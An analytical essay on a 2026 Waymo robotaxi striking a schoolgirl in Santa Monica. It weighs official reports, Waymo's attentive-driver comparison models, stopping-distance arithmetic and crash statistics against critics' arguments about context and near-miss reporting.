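The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) is a preliminary account based on footage from the car and a school surveillance camera. After dropping off a passenger at the stop sign in front of the school, the empty car turned left and drove north on 24th Street at 17 mph. Five vehicles were queueing in the opposite lane for the stop sign. The girl got out on the kerb side of the last one and crossed quickly between it and the tall SUV in front. The car braked but hit her near its front right headlight. She fell, then walked to the far kerb.

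The NTSB gives the time as about 8:30 on a clear, dry morning. Police had first put it at 7:40 and reported no injuries, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press' *Student Involved in Low-Speed Collision with Waymo Autonomous Vehicle*. They also said the child crossed away from the crosswalk and the guard on duty. The speed limit where the car hit her was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier.

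NHTSA opened an investigation five days after the crash. Its opening document, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (NHTSA, 2026), mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. The agency is asking whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" in those surroundings. It also plans to examine how the software is meant to behave near schools at drop-off time, whether it obeys speed limits, and what the car did after the impact. The NTSB had not determined the probable cause when it released its preliminary account on 3 March 2026.

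### What Waymo's model assumes

Waymo says in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that the car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. The NTSB confirms the initial speed but gives no impact speed. According to Waymo's "peer-reviewed model", a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. If that is right, the difference matters, because a car has more than five times as much kinetic energy at 14 mph as at 6 mph.

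Waymo doesn't name the model. Philip Koopman thinks the claim follows the approach of NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict"). This is plausible, since Waymo has used NIEON as a benchmark for years. Waymo's researchers fitted it to recordings of near-crashes in which the driver was already looking at the hazard (Kusano, 2023). NIEON sets a standard of attention that no human driver can keep up, because everybody looks away from the road sometimes.

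The model's reaction time varies with the situation. Waymo (2026) describes NIEON and a newer model as based on the idea that drivers try to minimise surprise. A driver expects other road users to behave in certain ways and reacts when their behaviour departs far enough from that, so her reaction time depends partly on what she was expecting. A parent watching the gaps in a queue for children should be less surprised when one appears, and may brake sooner.

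### Stopping from a lower speed

Waymo hasn't published the reaction time or braking rate behind the 14 mph figure, but simple mechanics gives some idea of what the figure implies. A car travelling at speed $v$, whose brakes take hold after a delay $t$ and then slow it at a constant rate $a$, needs a distance of

$$d=vt+\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

to stop. The distance a car brakes over is proportional to the drop in the square of its speed. In miles per hour, that drop is $17^2-6^2=253$ for Waymo's car and $17^2-14^2=93$ for the imagined human. If both brake at 7 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road, the car braked over 3.6 metres and the human would have braked over 1.3. At 17 mph, the difference of 2.3 metres takes 0.3 seconds to cover. On these assumptions, Waymo's claim is that the car began braking 0.3 seconds sooner than an attentive person would have.

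By the same arithmetic, the car would have stopped before reaching her if it had been driving slightly slower, at 15 mph, when she appeared. Stopping from 15 mph requires a drop of $15^2=225$ in the square of the speed, which is less than the 253 that the car achieved. This result does not depend on the assumed braking rate or delay, provided that both stay the same, because a slower car also covers less ground before it brakes. The speed limit on the stretch that had just ended was 15 mph.

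The result for the human driver does depend on the delays before braking. Suppose Waymo's car took 0.5 seconds to start braking and the human would have taken 0.8. The girl would then have appeared about 7.4 metres ahead of the car.

| Driver | Speed | Delay | Distance needed to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's car | 17 mph | 0.5 s | 7.9 m | Hits her at 6 mph |
| Attentive human | 17 mph | 0.8 s | 10.2 m | Hits her at 14 mph |
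| Waymo's car | 15 mph | 0.5 s | 6.6 m | Stops 0.8 m short |
| Attentive human | 15 mph | 0.8 s | 8.6 m | Hits her at 9 mph |
| Attentive human | 10 mph | 0.8 s | 5.0 m | Stops 2.4 m short |
| Slower human | 10 mph | 1.3 s | 7.2 m | Stops 0.2 m short |

The attentive human could have stopped in time from about 13 mph. This limit hardly changes if the car's delay is assumed to be 0.3 or 0.7 seconds, with the human's still 0.3 seconds longer. So driving 4 mph slower would have more than made up for the human's slower reaction. Slowing down also adds little time, since passing 100 metres of queue at 10 mph instead of 17 takes about nine seconds longer.

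The distances are approximate because brakes take a moment to reach full force and Waymo's speeds are rounded. But the girl had almost finished crossing in front of the car from its left when its right headlight hit her. If the car had arrived even slightly later, she might have gotten clear.

### Was the car already being careful?

Koopman, in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, objects that such a model covers only what happens once the hazard is visible, not whether the driver should have been more cautious beforehand. He compares the car with a "careful and competent" driver, who adjusts to the risks apparent in a scene, and he doesn't consider it unusual for a child to step out from between cars at drop-off time. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), he adds that such a driver might have taken a different route.

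The objection to the model is sound, because Waymo's comparison assumes the human driver has the car's speed and position, so it can't show that the speed was sensible. But Koopman also contrasts the careful human with a robot that drives obliviously at the speed limit. That contrast is less fair here, since the car was going 8 mph below the limit when the girl appeared.

The low speed doesn't prove that the car was being careful either. It had just turned from a stop sign and may still have been accelerating. If the girl appeared 7.4 metres ahead, the car was only about 5 metres past the end of the 15 mph stretch at that moment. A car can go from 15 to 17 mph in that distance with ordinary acceleration, so it may have been driving at the 15 mph limit and sped up as soon as the limit rose. A driver going slowly because of the children would have had no reason to speed up there, since the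 children were just as likely to run out after that point as before it.

Waymo could check this from its own records by comparing how fast its cars pass that spot on school mornings and on Sundays. If the speeds are the same, the cars aren't responding to drop-off time. If they are lower on school mornings, Waymo would need to find out whether the cars slow for the children or just for the traffic, perhaps by looking at mornings with a queue but nobody on foot. Nobody knows yet whether an ordinary careful parent would have been doing 10 mph or 20, but the school's camera might show how fast human drivers were passing the queue that morning.

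Waymo's newer model, ReD (for Reference Driver), could help answer the missing question. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026), published in Nature Communications, describes the research behind it. NIEON mainly models when a person would react. ReD also models how a driver updates beliefs about other people's intentions and chooses between braking and swerving. Waymo says it can show a competent driver avoiding a conflict before it starts. Waymo's announcement gives no result for Santa Monica. To produce one, someone would have to decide how strongly a competent driver expects a child to step out of such a queue, which is largely what Waymo and Koopman disagree about.

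### Constant attention as a substitute for understanding

A computer never looks at a phone or gets drunk, and it can watch every direction at once. If inattention causes many more crashes than misreading a situation does, Waymo's cars could be much safer than human drivers even with a poor understanding of context, such as what to expect near a school.

An early Waymo simulation, described by The Robot Report, supports this. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017, then replaced a human driver with either the NIEON model or its own system. NIEON prevented 62 per cent of the crashes and Waymo's system 75 per cent. The company ran the test itself, and only in simulation, but attention and a normal human reaction were enough to prevent most of these crashes.

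Koopman counters that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records. So safety depends on more than reflexes, but anticipation may not explain the difference, because young drivers also take more risks.

A simple rule could also have prevented the Santa Monica collision. A car with a map of schools and a clock could drive past each school at 10 mph during drop-off without understanding why. The rule would be a good one, but it wouldn't cover other situations where children run into the road, such as near ice-cream vans or after football matches. A driver who knows why schools call for caution doesn't need a separate rule for each of these situations.

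### How often Waymo's cars crash

Peer-reviewed comparisons of actual driving favour Waymo. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) reports that one of these, by Waymo's own researchers in 2024, found a crash rate 55 per cent below that of human drivers. *Rise of the machines* is itself a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is independent of Waymo, but it hasn't yet passed peer review. It compares about 50 million driverless miles with 222 billion miles driven by humans in the same cities and years, excluding freeways.

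Until June 2025, companies had to report even tiny scrapes involving driverless cars, while human drivers often don't report such scrapes to the police. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the description of each driverless crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it. They kept 64 of Waymo's crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

| Source | Driverless miles | Outcome | Compared with human drivers |
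|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million, to the end of 2024 | Crashes worth reporting to police | 68% lower |
| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million, to the end of 2024 | Crashes with an injury | 81% lower |
| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million, to the end of 2024 | Crashes with a pedestrian | 76% lower, but inconclusive |
| Waymo (2026) | Over 220 million, to March 2026 | Crashes with any reported injury | 82% lower |
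| Waymo (2026) | Over 220 million, to March 2026 | Crashes with a serious or fatal injury | 94% lower |

The two sources, one of them independent, agree closely on injuries. The pedestrian result rests on a single Waymo crash. At the human rate there would have been about four, but chance alone would produce one or none about 8 per cent of the time. Waymo's own figures, which cover many more miles, are better for pedestrians. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* quotes the company's estimate of 92 per cent fewer crashes that injure pedestrians. The same article reviews 78 serious crashes between August 2025 and March 2026. In 48 of them, somebody else drove into the back of a vehicle.

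Part of Waymo's advantage on injuries has nothing to do with how well its cars drive. In nearly half of the crashes that Teoh's team counted, the Waymo was empty, so there were fewer people to hurt. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes were also on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 per cent of human drivers' crashes, which suggests that Waymo's cars drive on slower streets. Waymo has begun to address such differences. *Waymo research* (Awan, 2026) reports that a journal has accepted two of the company's studies on how time and place affect crash risk.

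The human average also includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Teoh's team note that it reflects how people actually drive, not how well they could. The average is the right comparison for estimating how many crashes robotaxis prevent, but a low standard for judging whether a car understands traffic situations as well as an attentive driver does.

### What the averages leave out

Many of Waymo's mistakes never appear in crash statistics. CNN (2026) reviewed police reports, calls for service and records of city council meetings, and found hundreds of incidents in which the company's cars seemed confused by everyday situations. Complaints from San Francisco described close calls with schoolchildren, crossing guards and wheelchair users, according to SFist's (2026) summary of the review. Officials in Austin said the cars had got in the way of emergency services, including during the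 response to a mass shooting.

Waymo replied that such incidents are a tiny fraction of its millions of rides. That is probably true, but CNN's count can't establish the rate, because people don't report every close call and federal and state rules don't require Waymo to track near misses fully. CNN also examined about 1,200 crashes that Waymo had reported. According to the summary in HeadTopics' *Waymo*, the company's cars weren't at fault in most of them, and none of the crashes where they seemed responsible caused a serious injury.

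A crash rate averaged over mostly ordinary miles can hide poor performance in unusual situations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that human drivers have 4 crashes per million miles, 0.1 of them in unusual situations such as a drop-off queue or a junction with a police officer. Over the same distance, a driverless system has 0.3 crashes in ordinary driving and 1.0 in unusual situations. Its total of 1.3 is about 68 per cent below the human rate, but it crashes ten times as often as people in the unusual situations, where context matters most.

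The crash descriptions make this extreme case unlikely for Waymo. In the example, three-quarters of the system's crashes result from its own failures in unusual situations. Teoh's team judged that Waymo's car was the main contributor, or may have been, in only 10 of its 64 crashes, or 0.2 per million miles for failures of every kind. But their data end in 2024 and exclude freeways, where Waymo's cars later drove into closed lanes. The data also leave out mistakes that hurt nobody, such as most of those around school buses. If the girl in Santa Monica had run out a second later, nothing would have appeared in the statistics, even if the car was driving too fast for the scene.

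### Trusting the average, the situation and the failures

Someone choosing between a Waymo and an ordinary taxi mainly needs to know how safe each is on average. There is good evidence that Waymo is safe on average on the roads where it has driven for years. Discarding that evidence because of one collision would be a mistake, since human drivers injure people on the same roads far more often.

A crossing guard outside a school needs instead to know what the car will do when a child steps out there, and a low crash rate across four cities is little help in predicting that. In the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026), experts likewise say that current data reflect limited operating conditions. To trust the car at her crossing, the guard would need results from many school drop-offs, including how fast the cars approached.

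Koopman expects the public to judge robotaxis crash by crash, asking whether a competent person would have avoided each one. He may well be right. But it would be unfair to use this as the only test of safety, because it counts the crashes that a person would have avoided and leaves out those that the car avoided but a person would not have. It is still a good way to find out which situations a car handles badly.

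Other road users also need to foresee how a driver may fail, and they know roughly how human drivers go wrong. A crossing guard who sees a driver looking at a phone can keep the children back, but a self-driving car that stops for a school bus and then sets off again gives no such warning. In CNN's coverage, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith makes the related point that robotaxis are replacing one set of transport problems with another, and people have had much less practice with the new set.

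The company also needs failures to be foreseeable, because it can't keep its cars away from a danger it hasn't thought of. In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, Koopman argues that restrictions on where and when the cars drive are hard to get right, and asks why anyone should expect the next quick fix to work after three conspicuous failures. He also asks whether a move towards end-to-end learning has made repairs harder, but doesn't claim that it has.

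People can lack this kind of trust in a car even when it is very safe on average. A car could also be entirely predictable and still drive badly, for instance by stopping abruptly whenever someone raises a hand. Records of near misses would help the public and regulators learn how driverless cars fail, before somebody gets hurt. Arizona lawmakers proposed requiring companies to report near misses, but the bill did not advance.
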